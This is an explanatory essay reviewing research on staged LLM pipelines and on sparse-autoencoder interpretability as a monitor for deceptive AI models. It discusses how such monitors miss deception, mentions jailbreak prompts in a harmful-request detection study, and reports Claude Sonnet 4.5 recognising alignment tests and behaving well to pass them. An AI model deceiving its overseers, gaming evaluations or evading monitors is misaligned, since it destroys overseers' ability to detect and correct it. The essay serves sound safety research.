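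The team also hoped to predict, from the instructions alone, which stage would lose accuracy. Their rule was that a lossy handover hurts a stage that may output only an arithmetic expression, but not one that may reason step by step. Before running two new pipelines, they registered seven predictions, four of which could separate this rule from a simpler one based only on the type of handover. Three of the four failed and the other could not be scored, so they counted the rule as refuted. In one of the new pipelines, both kinds of stage came after equally lossy handovers, and the rule predicted a loss only at the expression-only stage. For gemma-3-12B, however, giving the problem back to that stage recovered 9 points, while giving it back to the step-by-step stage recovered 46. A team therefore has to measure each stage separately to find out where its pipeline loses accuracy.

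The strict version is a harsh test. Each stage sees only the previous stage's output, without the problem or any earlier outputs, so the tax includes the loss from withholding both. The same team's next paper notes that no widely used framework for building such pipelines works this way by default. The tax was also smaller on the one non-mathematical task the team could measure cleanly, though only two models gave usable results there.

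### When later stages recover

In their next paper, *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, the same four researchers (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) deliberately introduced errors into a pipeline's first stage. They ran four open-weight models on 120 GSM-Hard problems, using a pipeline whose four stages extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute it and format the answer. Each time, they inserted a false step and a wrong answer into the first stage's output, then showed the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later stages. They use "re-derivability" to mean the extent to which a stage can rebuild what it needs by using the original problem.

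| Accuracy (%) | One call | Strict, no fault | Strict, fault | Problem shown to all later stages, no fault | Problem shown to all later stages, fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3 | 56.7 | 20.8 | 86.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | 69.2 | 20.0 | 80.8 | 57.5 |
| Phi-4 | 77.5 | 83.3 | 19.2 | 82.5 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |

Without a fault, a single call beat the strict pipeline on three of the four models, and on the fourth, Phi-4, the difference could be chance. The two Qwen models did worse in the pipeline because its later stages did not receive the problem. Once those stages had it, both models did about as well as with a single call. The same change closed only part of the gap for Llama, so splitting the task must have hurt its performance in some other way too. A different three-stage pipeline (understand, solve, answer) was not significantly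 different from a single call on any of the four models, so the way a team divides a task can affect performance more than the decision to divide it.

With the fault, the strict pipeline's accuracy fell to about 20% on the first three models. Showing later stages the original problem again raised it to nearly 60%, still 23 to 27 percentage points below the same pipeline without a fault. Llama did so badly in the strict pipeline that the fault made no detectable difference. Nearly all of the recovery came from showing the problem to the first stage after the fault. Qwen3-14B solved 25 of the 120 problems when no later stage had the original, 68 when the next stage had it, and 75 when either two or all three stages did.

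Showing later stages the original problem doesn't always make up for an earlier fault. In a grid-navigation task, the fault reduced Qwen3-14B to 2.5% of its normal accuracy, and showing the problem raised that to only 22.5%. Phi-4 rose from 3% to 6% of its normal accuracy on the same task, but from 30% to 92.5% on a logic task. A wrong input can also do more harm than a meaningless one, though this seems to depend on the model. When every later stage could see the GSM-Hard problem, replacing the faulty message with meaningless filler of the same length raised Phi-4's score by 24 points but lowered Qwen3-14B's by 19.

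The same study tested a stage that only checks the work. A checker that had the original problem beat one that didn't by 36 to 61 points, depending on the model. The checker without the problem corrected no errors on either Qwen model, and on pipelines with no fault it lowered accuracy by 19 points for Phi-4 and 13 for Llama. These comparisons were exploratory, and Bu and colleagues settled their analysis plan after seeing the main accuracy figures. But the effects are large, and they suggest that a checker with nothing independent to compare the work against may only add another stage that can fail.

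Checking also gets harder further down the pipeline. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, the language model GPT-4o detected 72.0% of false claims at the first stage and 50.9% at the fourth. Checking only at the end reduced the share of errors that survived from 60.7% to 58.4%. According to the paper, this is because the later stages transform the text so much that the information needed to test the original claim is gone. In the accounts example, a checker at the end would see a growth rate of 8.3% but not the cost figure behind it.

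### Counting errors in both directions

The third study lets us count directly how often a later stage fails when its input is right and succeeds when its input is wrong. *Show Me the Answer* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds items on dashboards, which are screens filled with charts. Given a request such as "Find the highest bar in the lower right corner bar chart", it draws a box around that bar. The system has two stages, and only some of their parts are language models. The first stage finds the right chart and crops the picture to it, using an object detector, a ranking by chart type, position and text, and a check by a model that handles both pictures and words. The second stage finds the item in the crop, using a model trained to locate things in images.

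The researchers counted a stage as right if the area shared by its box and the correct box was more than half the area the two covered together. Over 414 examples, the first stage was right in 376. The whole pipeline failed in 150 of those 376, and it succeeded in 14 of the 38 where the first stage was wrong. In the formula above, *p* is 0.91, *a* is 0.60 and *r* is 0.37, which gives the pipeline's actual success rate of 58%.

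In 135 of the 150 failures, the second stage also failed when the researchers gave it a perfect crop, so the handover was not to blame. In the other 15, it succeeded on the perfect crop but failed on the one it actually received. Zhang and colleagues explain that a crop can overlap the chart enough to pass the test and still cut off the item.

In 12 of the 14 successes, by the researchers' account, the first stage's box failed the overlap test but still contained the item, so the second stage had what it needed and was not quite repairing an error. Both counts arise because the test measures how well a box fits the chart, while the second stage needs a crop that includes the item. A company that scored its SAE by how accurately it reconstructs a model's activity could make a similar mistake if the labeller needed something else from the SAE.

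The first stage's errors only slightly reduced the number of final successes. With perfect crops, the second stage succeeded on 252 of the 414 examples. With the crops it actually received, it lost 30 of those and gained 18 others, for a total of 240. The net loss was 12 examples, or about three percentage points. Multiplying the two stages' separate success rates would have predicted 229 successes, which is slightly too low. Both stages were right on only 225 examples, so at least 15 of the successes came when one or both stages had failed their own tests, which could not happen in a true chain, where every stage must succeed.

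Splitting the task also raised accuracy on the 214 test examples to 66.8%, from 26.2% for the same system without its first stage. Most of what the crop removes from a dashboard is other charts, which only make the search harder, whereas the first stage in the maths pipelines threw away things that later stages needed. The picture-and-word check raised the first stage's success rate from 81.3% to 92.1%. It uses the whole dashboard, with the proposed chart outlined in red, so it can compare the proposal against the original, just as the checker that worked in the maths pipelines could.

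### From maths problems to safety methods

These results give a safety team good reason to test its handovers separately from its stages. In the company's monitor, the labeller reduces dozens of passages to a single line, much as the first maths stage reduced a problem to a list. The team could give the person who selects features the passages as well as the labels, which would restore the original material just after a handover that loses information. This would be an easy change, though none of these studies tested it on feature labels.

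That repair works only if the recipient can use the original. A person can notice a bad label by reading the passages, but nobody can read the model's raw activity, so a later stage can't go back to it to recover a deception feature that the SAE never formed. Showing the maths problem again worked because a later call could solve it from scratch, and a single call usually did at least as well as the repaired pipeline. Across the four-stage comparisons in *The Decomposition Tax*, one call was on average 12 points more accurate than the pipeline in which every stage had the problem. Researchers build interpretability pipelines because no single step can do the whole job. I therefore expect repair to be weakest in the early stages of a deception monitor, where a missed feature does the most damage.

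The sizes of the losses probably won't carry over. The models in the maths studies had at most 24 billion parameters, far fewer than researchers generally assume the leading commercial systems have. In the first study, three newer models lost 23 points on average, compared with 34 for three older ones. The stages in both maths studies passed text to one another, while an SAE passes on numbers, so its errors may behave differently. The injected fault was also a single harmless mistake, always in the same place. Bu and colleagues note that this test doesn't cover an adversary who chooses the fault. A deceptive model could be such an adversary.

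All three studies also relied on knowing the right answers. Zhang and colleagues could separate the 135 failures from the 15 because they had the correct chart and the correct box for every example. To do the same for its monitor, the company would need to know which feature actually represents deception, what its label should be, and whether each test model was deceptive. It can settle the last question by training some models to deceive, but nobody has a set of correct features and labels to check against.

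## The interpretability pipeline, stage by stage

Researchers have no correct features and labels to check against, so they test the stages of a pipeline like the company's indirectly. They train the same SAE twice and compare the results, use artificial data whose features they chose themselves, or replace the language model with a random one and see whether the scores drop. Most of this work concerns the SAE and the labeller. They have measured much less about the selection of labels and the release decision, where the company turns a list of labels into a judgement about danger.

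### Decomposition

For each word or piece of a word that the model reads, the SAE receives a list of numbers, *x*, from one layer of the model. In Gemma-2-9b, an open-weight model from Google, that list has 3,584 numbers. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns *x* into a longer list, *z*, with one number per feature, most of them zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds *x* from the active features, which are those with nonzero numbers. Each feature has a fixed direction (a list of numbers as long as *x*), and the decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its number in *z*, then adds up the results.

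Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over a large amount of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt list, so the first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the activities of all the features. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Many newer SAEs limit the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the *k* largest activities and sets the rest to zero.

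The formula doesn't measure meaning. Researchers hope that an SAE will score best when the few parts it uses to rebuild the activity are the ones the model itself uses. But the formula doesn't always identify those parts. If two features had the same direction, using one with an activity of 6 would give the same reconstruction and penalty as using both with an activity of 3 each. An SAE could therefore represent deception in one feature or split it between two with the same training score.

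In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the hope on artificial data. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and built each data point by adding about 20 of them. Then they trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all the true features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200) but still explained about two thirds of the variance in the data, which would normally be considered a fairly good reconstruction. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types explained 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

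A company that checked only how well its SAE reconstructs the activity would not notice these misses. If deception is rare in the text it uses for training, a deception feature would be the kind that the SAEs in this experiment mostly failed to find. Real features are not independent random directions, though, so the exact percentages would probably differ in a real model.

We don't know the true features of a real model, but two SAEs trained in the same way should at least find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines their starting values. They paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other, once by comparing encoders and once by comparing decoders. A feature counted as shared if both comparisons gave it the same counterpart,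 each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) On Pythia-160M, a small research model, the two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features. On Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had about 131,000 features, they shared 30%.

Training more SAEs didn't solve the problem. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Larger SAEs also agreed less than smaller ones, which counts against the hope that a big enough SAE will list everything in a model. TopK SAEs, the type that did best on the artificial data, agreed less than older ones trained with the sparsity penalty.

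Some features that failed to recur looked good. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest counterpart in the second SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. If a deception feature behaved like this, the company's monitor could depend on which random seed its researchers used.

Features that differ between SAEs aren't necessarily wrong, because the SAEs may be dividing the same region of activity space in different ways. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, which isn't directly comparable with the 42% on Pythia because the model, the SAEs and the matching rule all differ. Most features reappeared either in nearly every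 run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels tended to mention capital letters, punctuation and parts of words. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the labels alone with 88% accuracy. Removing the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions. But each SAE's unstable features, taken together, covered nearly the same region of activity space as those of the other SAEs.

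That is reassuring for a researcher who wants to explain a model's average behaviour, but the company is looking for a rare sign of deception. A feature active on one word in 10,000 will hardly affect average predictions, even if it is the only feature that reveals the deception.

Agreement between SAEs can be improved, but with drawbacks. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs and used the ones that recurred most to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activity about as well as an ordinary SAE. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights. On the tiny Pythia-70M, this raised the share of features that passed the strict matching test across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. It also left about 90% of the features inactive, with 1,699 out of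 16,384 remaining in the SAE they studied most closely. By those figures, the number of shared features rose from at most 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the one in percentage terms.

More training data helps too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of activity with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). On Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave nearly as good a reconstruction as the reference, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. None of these improvements shows that the recurring features are the right ones. SAEs could agree perfectly and all miss the same rare feature, and a method that keeps whatever recurs most may even discard such a feature.

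SAEs have a mixed record against simpler methods on practical tasks, and some of their better scores may mean little. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activity while keeping one part at or near its random starting values. They froze the decoder directions in one version and the encoder in another. In a third, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. These baselines scored nearly as well as normal SAEs for their labels (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on detecting known concepts from a few features (0.69 compared with 0.72). On changing one fact without disturbing others, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal SAEs.

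The third baseline, which matched the normal SAEs on label scores, is less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room to learn a good deal in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. The result shows that a severely restricted SAE can still get nearly the usual scores, so those scores are poor evidence that the features are the model's own. It doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing.

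### Labelling and scoring

The labeller sees each passage with the relevant words marked. A second language model, which can't see the feature's activity, scores the label by using it to predict that activity. In "detection" scoring, the second model decides which passages contain the feature. In "fuzzing", it decides whether the marks in a passage are on the right words. Guessing scores 0.5 on both, and a perfect label scores 1. In "simulation", the second model predicts how strongly the feature is active on each word, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the true values.

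Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores would fall if the model had learned nothing. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In the largest model, fuzzing scores were about the same as for the trained version, but the gap was wider in small models.

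The scoring method did detect one kind of meaningless input. When the researchers gave every word a new random code each time it occurred, the scores fell to roughly chance. A model with random weights, by contrast, gives a word the same code each time, so an SAE can form a feature for "the" and a labeller can describe it accurately. Features from random models mostly responded to one word or a few. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts.

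So the labels on a random model can be correct and deserve their high scores. But a high score only means that the label predicts when the feature is active. The label "the word 'lie'" could score nearly 1 without giving the company any evidence about whether its model lies.

The scores also depend heavily on how researchers produce them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the text corpus, the random draw of passages from it, the labelling model and the wording of the labels. They used four scoring methods on Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. In every case, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than SAE type did. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and SAE type for less than 7%.

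The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, which hid the rise and fall of individual features' scores. The researchers measured how consistent the scores were with the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score, and they counted anything below 0.5 as poor. Under different random draws, it was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus for detection scores, and about zero for simulation scores. Detection scores were more consistent when the labelling model changed, with values of 0.75 and 0.85.

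A measurement can be useful even if this value is low. If the features are about equally easy to describe, small errors are enough to reorder them. A feature for computer code should also behave differently on Wikipedia than on a collection of programs. But a single score still isn't trustworthy, because the result could be quite different if the company rescored its "deception" label on fresh passages.

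Averaging over many draws could make detection scores more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, the standard way to estimate the effect of averaging, gives about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach an intraclass correlation of 0.75, which is usually considered good. That is feasible for a few dozen features but would take a lot of computation for thousands. Averaging would not help simulation scores, because their correlation is near zero.

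### What three experts found in one SAE

A bad score doesn't show whether the SAE or the labeller caused it. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a visual tool to help people find the cause and tried it on an SAE with 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9b. For each feature, the tool showed passages that activated the feature, labels from three language models and three scores for each label. Three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience each went through three stages of inspection.

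In the first stage, they compared pairs of features with similar directions, looking for concepts that the SAE had split arbitrarily. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Both labels were accurate, so scoring them one at a time would not have revealed the problem. A deception feature with arbitrary exceptions like this would seriously weaken the company's monitor.

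In the second stage, the experts decided whether the labels matched the pattern in the passages. Features whose labels didn't match went on to the third stage, where the experts looked for the cause. If they saw a pattern of wording or context that the labels had missed, they blamed the labeller. If they found no pattern, they called the feature noisy and blamed the SAE.

Each expert made between 138 and 168 judgements in about two hours. A classifier trained on those judgements then filled in the rest, giving these totals:

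| Expert | Well explained | Labeller missed the pattern | Noisy feature | Arbitrary split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8,403 | 801 | 7,123 | 57 |
| Second | 7,567 | 1,430 | 7,369 | 18 |
| Third | 7,319 | 1,410 | 7,613 | 42 |

The SAE caused 84 to 90% of the failures, counting both noisy features and arbitrary splits. If that is right, a better labeller could fix at most 16% of them.

The totals depend mostly on the classifier, which was not very good. The experts themselves assigned a final category to only 88, 85 and 106 features. One of the researchers behind the tool, with help from a language model, made a reference set by reviewing the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with this set using macro-F1, which averages performance over the five categories and is 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' own judgements scored between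 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's between 0.23 and 0.29. The reference set is one person's interpretation, and it contains many difficult cases because the tool steered the experts towards features on which its classifier was uncertain.

The experts' own judgements nevertheless support the main finding. Of the failures they identified by hand, 80 to 89% came from the SAE. The share is still 69 to 81% without the arbitrary splits, which the experts had deliberately looked for. The evidence is weaker for noisy features, because a person who finds no pattern may have overlooked one. For example, the second expert at first rejected the label "missing" for one feature because few passages seemed to match, but accepted it after a closer look showed that the passages expressed the idea in phrases such as "citation omitted".

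Kim and colleagues also tested a rule that sorted features without human involvement, using their scores and other automatic measures. Of the noisy features in the reference set, the rule wrongly passed 58% as well explained and correctly identified only 10%. The experts' sessions, including the classifier's additions, identified between 67 and 87%. However, the rule was lenient, passing features with an average score above 0.35 on scales where guessing earns 0.5. A stricter cut-off would presumably have passed fewer noisy features.

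The rule recognised more of the well-explained features than the experts did (84%, against 55 to 75%). Overall, the rule scored 0.36 and the individual experts between 0.37 and 0.41. Pooling all three experts raised the score to 0.62, mainly because their own judgements replaced the classifier's. The company should therefore have several people read the passages behind each label it intends to rely on. The experts needed about a minute per judgement, so checking 50 labels that mention deception would take each person an hour or two. This check would miss any deception feature that the labeller had given an unrelated label, such as "dialogue in novels".

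### Selection

Someone searches the feature labels for words such as "lie", "deceive" and "conceal", puts a few of the matching features on a watchlist, and sets the level of activity at which each one triggers an alarm. This stage obviously fails if the watchlist leaves out the right feature. It can also fail, less obviously, if a chosen feature is accurately labeled but has little to do with whether the model is dangerous.

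A label describes the text in which a feature is active, but danger depends on what the model does. As with Segerie's gun feature, an accurate label such as "statements the speaker knows to be false" may show only that the model can recognise such statements, an ability that an honest model also needs to warn users about fraud. The monitor works only if the feature is also active when the model itself misleads a user, and the labeller may never have seen such a passage.

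Researchers can test part of this by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity while it generates text and seeing how the text changes. Jedryszek and Crook did this on Pythia-70M and used GPT-5.1 to judge whether the text had moved towards the concept in the label. Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 trials (6.3%) with an ordinary SAE and in 72 of 555 (13.0%) with their weight penalty. A feature's label score barely predicted whether steering with it would succeed. The correlation was 0.06 with the ordinary SAE, which could be chance, and 0.14 with the penalty.

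The experiment used a single steering strength, which may have been too weak for some features. Pythia-70M is also a very small model, and a larger one might show a closer connection. But on this evidence the company can't assume that a feature with a high-scoring "deception" label has any effect on deceptive behaviour.

The company also shouldn't use the scores to shorten its watchlist. When van der Ben and colleagues ranked features by simulation or detection scores, the top tens from two random draws overlapped about as much as they would by chance, or less. If a company had 60 features whose labels mention deception and monitored only the ten with the highest scores, a new draw could give it a different ten.

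The team could monitor all 60 features instead, but it would get more false alarms. If each feature wrongly flagged 1% of honest models, independently of the others, ten features would together flag about 10% and 60 would flag about 45%. The team could raise the alarm thresholds to compensate, but it would then risk missing a deceptive model.

### Decision

Suppose the company ran 300 test conversations, drawn at random from the kind of use it expects, and none set off the alarm. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such conversations would set it off, because at a rate of 1% there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no alarms (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a million conversations a day, that still allows for almost 10,000 alarms a day. More importantly, the calculation covers only alarms, so if the model can deceive people without activating the chosen features, running more conversations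 of the same kind won't reveal the deception.

To draw a conclusion about honesty, the company needs to know how often its monitor catches deceptive models. Call that rate *s*, and let π be the chance that the model is deceptive, as estimated before the test. If the monitor never raises a false alarm, then:

P(deceptive, given no alarm) = π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

With π at 10%, a clean result from a monitor that catches 90% of deceptive models lowers the chance that the model is deceptive to 1.1%. If the monitor catches half of them, the chance falls to 5.3%, and if it catches none, the chance stays at 10%. The company sees the same clean result in each case, so its evidence about *s* limits how much reassurance it can justifiably take from that result.

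An alarm is easier to deal with, because the team can read the conversation and decide whether the model was deceiving anyone. Silence gives them nothing to read. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda without results so far, proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice that something is wrong. In one of its examples, a patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight, and an AI system diagnoses a lung infection. The explanation reports that features for lung infection are strongly active and features for air travel are not active at all. A doctor can learn something from that silence because they know that the flight matters. (Many would think of a blood clot before jet lag, the alternative that Barez suggests.)

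The company can learn more from inactive features by adding conversations in which they should be active, such as ones where it asks the model to play a swindler. If the deception features stay inactive even then, the monitor misses at least that kind of deception, and a clean result elsewhere is weaker evidence of honesty. If they become active, the company knows that they respond to acted lies, but not whether they respond to real ones.

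### A calculation for the whole chain

The whole monitor works if it raises the alarm on a deceptive model. Here is one way to put numbers on that, with each step assuming that the earlier ones succeeded:

| Step | Chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE forms a feature for deception | 0.43 | Measured by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data, for the best type of SAE; assumed to hold for deception |
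| The labeller describes it correctly | 0.86 | Calculated from the totals of Kim and colleagues; assumed to hold for deception |
| Someone selects it | 0.90 | Assumed |
| It sets off the alarm when the model deceives, in at least one test conversation | 0.50 | Assumed |

The product is about 17%. If the company thought there was a 10% chance that its model was deceptive, a clean result from this monitor would lower that to about 8.5%.

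The 17% is too uncertain to quote. If the company used one of the other types of SAE, which recovered about 8% of the features, the total would be 3%. If deception were an easy feature to find, with a 90% chance of success, the total would be 35%. This one uncertain input can change the total more than tenfold, and two of the others are guesses.

Most published scores can't replace the guesses because they don't measure chances of success. A label score of 0.87 measures how well a language model can sort examples using the label, and guessing would score about 0.5. With an explained variance of 71%, 7% of the features were recovered in one test and 43% in another. The 30% agreement between SAEs isn't a success rate, since a feature that appears in only one of them may still be useful.

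Multiplying even real success rates can count the same failures twice. For example, the experts classified about 47% of features as well explained, but that figure is low mostly because of noisy features, which the 43% for the SAE already counts as failures. The 0.86 in the table avoids this by leaving out noisy features and arbitrary splits. Among the remaining features, the labels were right for 84 to 91%, depending on the expert.

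The first rate is also the share of true features in the artificial data that the SAE found, while the second is the share of an SAE's features that the experts judged to have good labels. A concept that the SAE missed would lower the first rate but not the second. Both rates are averages over many kinds of features, and deception could easily be harder to find or label than average, especially if the model has learned to hide it. The company would learn more from an end-to-end test on models it knows are deceptive.

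## Do combined interpretability methods work as a whole?

The 17% figure for the company's monitor is a guess about how its stages would behave together. An end-to-end test measures this directly. If the company trained 100 models to deceive and the monitor flagged 60 of them, the 17% would be wrong for that kind of deception, whatever the published figures for SAEs and labellers. If it flagged only two, the monitor would have failed, even if each stage had scored very well separately.

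In tests like this on related tasks, results depended a good deal on whether the people running the method could say in advance what they were looking for.

### When the concept has a name

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote passages that contained it, and the Gemma model wrote ordinary passages for comparison. The hardest comparison passages used a word for the concept in a different sense. The benchmark then measured how well the feature with the matching label distinguished the two kinds of passage. This tests the SAE and the labeller together, since a bad feature or a wrong label lowers the score.

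The detection score (AUROC) is the chance that a method rates a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. Wu and colleagues also tested steering, in which the model is given an unrelated instruction while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

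| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The best method for detecting concepts is very simple. It averages the model's activity over 72 passages with the concept, subtracts the average over 72 passages without it, and uses the difference as a direction. Even a classifier that only counts words, without looking inside the model, far outscored the labelled SAE feature. The artificial passages probably raise the word counter's score, because a language model that has to include a concept tends to use predictable words.

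The two SAE rows amount to an ablation. They use the same SAE, but in one the researchers ignored the feature labels and picked whichever feature best separated the 144 examples. That raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 and closed about 90% of the gap to the difference in means. So the pipeline did badly mainly because the labels led to the wrong features, and much less because small losses accumulated across its stages. Wu and colleagues partly attribute the poor result to the labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. But people use SAEs partly to avoid collecting labelled examples, and anyone who has the examples can do slightly better with the difference in means.

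Methods that were good at detection were not necessarily good at steering. The better-chosen SAE feature steered no better than the other one, and the linear probe, nearly the best detector, steered worse than either. Prompting was easily the best at steering, partly because companies train these models to follow instructions. A team therefore has to compare methods on the task it wants done, because a method's rank on one task is a poor predictor of its rank on another.

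Better labels can also improve steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on Stack Exchange posts. They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and kept the 50 best matches. For several of the site's forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9b about as well as LoRA, but less well than prompting. LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, had scored about 0.6 on that model in *AxBench*.

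The pipeline also screened features for their effect on the model's output. Removing this step made only a modest difference, so a good match with human tags was already a fair sign that a feature would steer the model. That is more encouraging than the result on tiny Pythia-70M, where label scores barely predicted steering. However, Jørgensen and Hansen could keep whichever concepts the SAE represented well, whereas the company has to monitor deception even if its SAE has no good feature for it.

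### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried a task closer to the company's. They wanted to detect, from the activity of Gemma 2 9B, when a user was asking for help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 unfamiliar ones from other collections. The unfamiliar prompts included jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safety training) that the training set lacked. Some only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

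A linear probe on the raw activity had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training prompts. Classifiers that used about 20 SAE features did very well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected these classifiers to do better than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up chance patterns in the training data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

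Bad labels can't explain this result, because the researchers chose the features using the known answers. To see whether the SAE was losing information, they trained a linear probe on its reconstruction of the activity. This probe's AUROC was lower than that of a probe on the raw activity by less than 0.001 on the training prompts, 0.002 on new prompts of the same kind, and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A team that checked only familiar prompts would have thought that using the reconstruction was harmless. Smith and colleagues also mention work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE-based ones at detecting deceptive behaviour, which is also the company's task.

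The SAE did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which led the researchers to realise that only their harmless prompts contained questions. They fixed this and similar flaws before the final comparison. The linear probe also benefited from these fixes, so the comparison slightly understates the SAE's contribution.

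Even this use may not need an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods could find such flaws about as well. The same study also combined SAE classifiers with ordinary ones, hoping each would correct the other's mistakes. These combinations did not consistently beat combinations of ordinary classifiers alone, although SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets.

### The pragmatic turn

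Smith and colleagues found their results disheartening but did not think these alone justified a change of direction. They also considered other groups' disappointing results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). SAEs had beaten good baselines mostly on narrow or contrived tasks. The team decided to give basic SAE research lower priority and keep SAEs as one tool among several.

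At the start of December 2025, Neel Nanda announced a broader change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team's written account, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends choosing a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and then a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and adding complexity only when those fail.

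This reflects the team's criticism of its own work. The team had spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct a model's activity more accurately from fewer features, without knowing how much accuracy anyone needed or what improvements would let people do. In terms of the company's pipeline, the team had been improving one stage's score without testing the whole pipeline.

Its main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers there found that the model's rate of misbehaviour on their existing alignment tests had dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. The researchers took a direction for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better, despite years of effort to find cleaner directions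 with them.

Such a result needs careful interpretation, because interfering with a model's activity might itself cause bad behaviour. Ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty, according to the post. A simple method has fewer parts that can fail, but researchers still have to show that it measures the right thing.

The team's preference for simple methods fits the compounding-failure argument, but it doesn't show that the team accepted the argument. The team compared results with baselines, rather than reasoning from the number of stages, and concluded that SAEs did not justify the amount of research the field was devoting to them. If a long pipeline had won those comparisons, the team would have favoured it under the same policy.

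Critics of the turn fear that a field which judges every idea by its score against a baseline will get better scores without understanding models any better. Newton and Darwin could hardly have said beforehand what their theories would be good for, and a demand for measurable benefits within a few years might have discouraged them. A narrower complaint is that researchers picked tasks on which interpretability had little chance of adding anything. If a team already has thousands of labelled examples of harmful requests, it can train a probe on them directly, leaving little for an SAE to discover.

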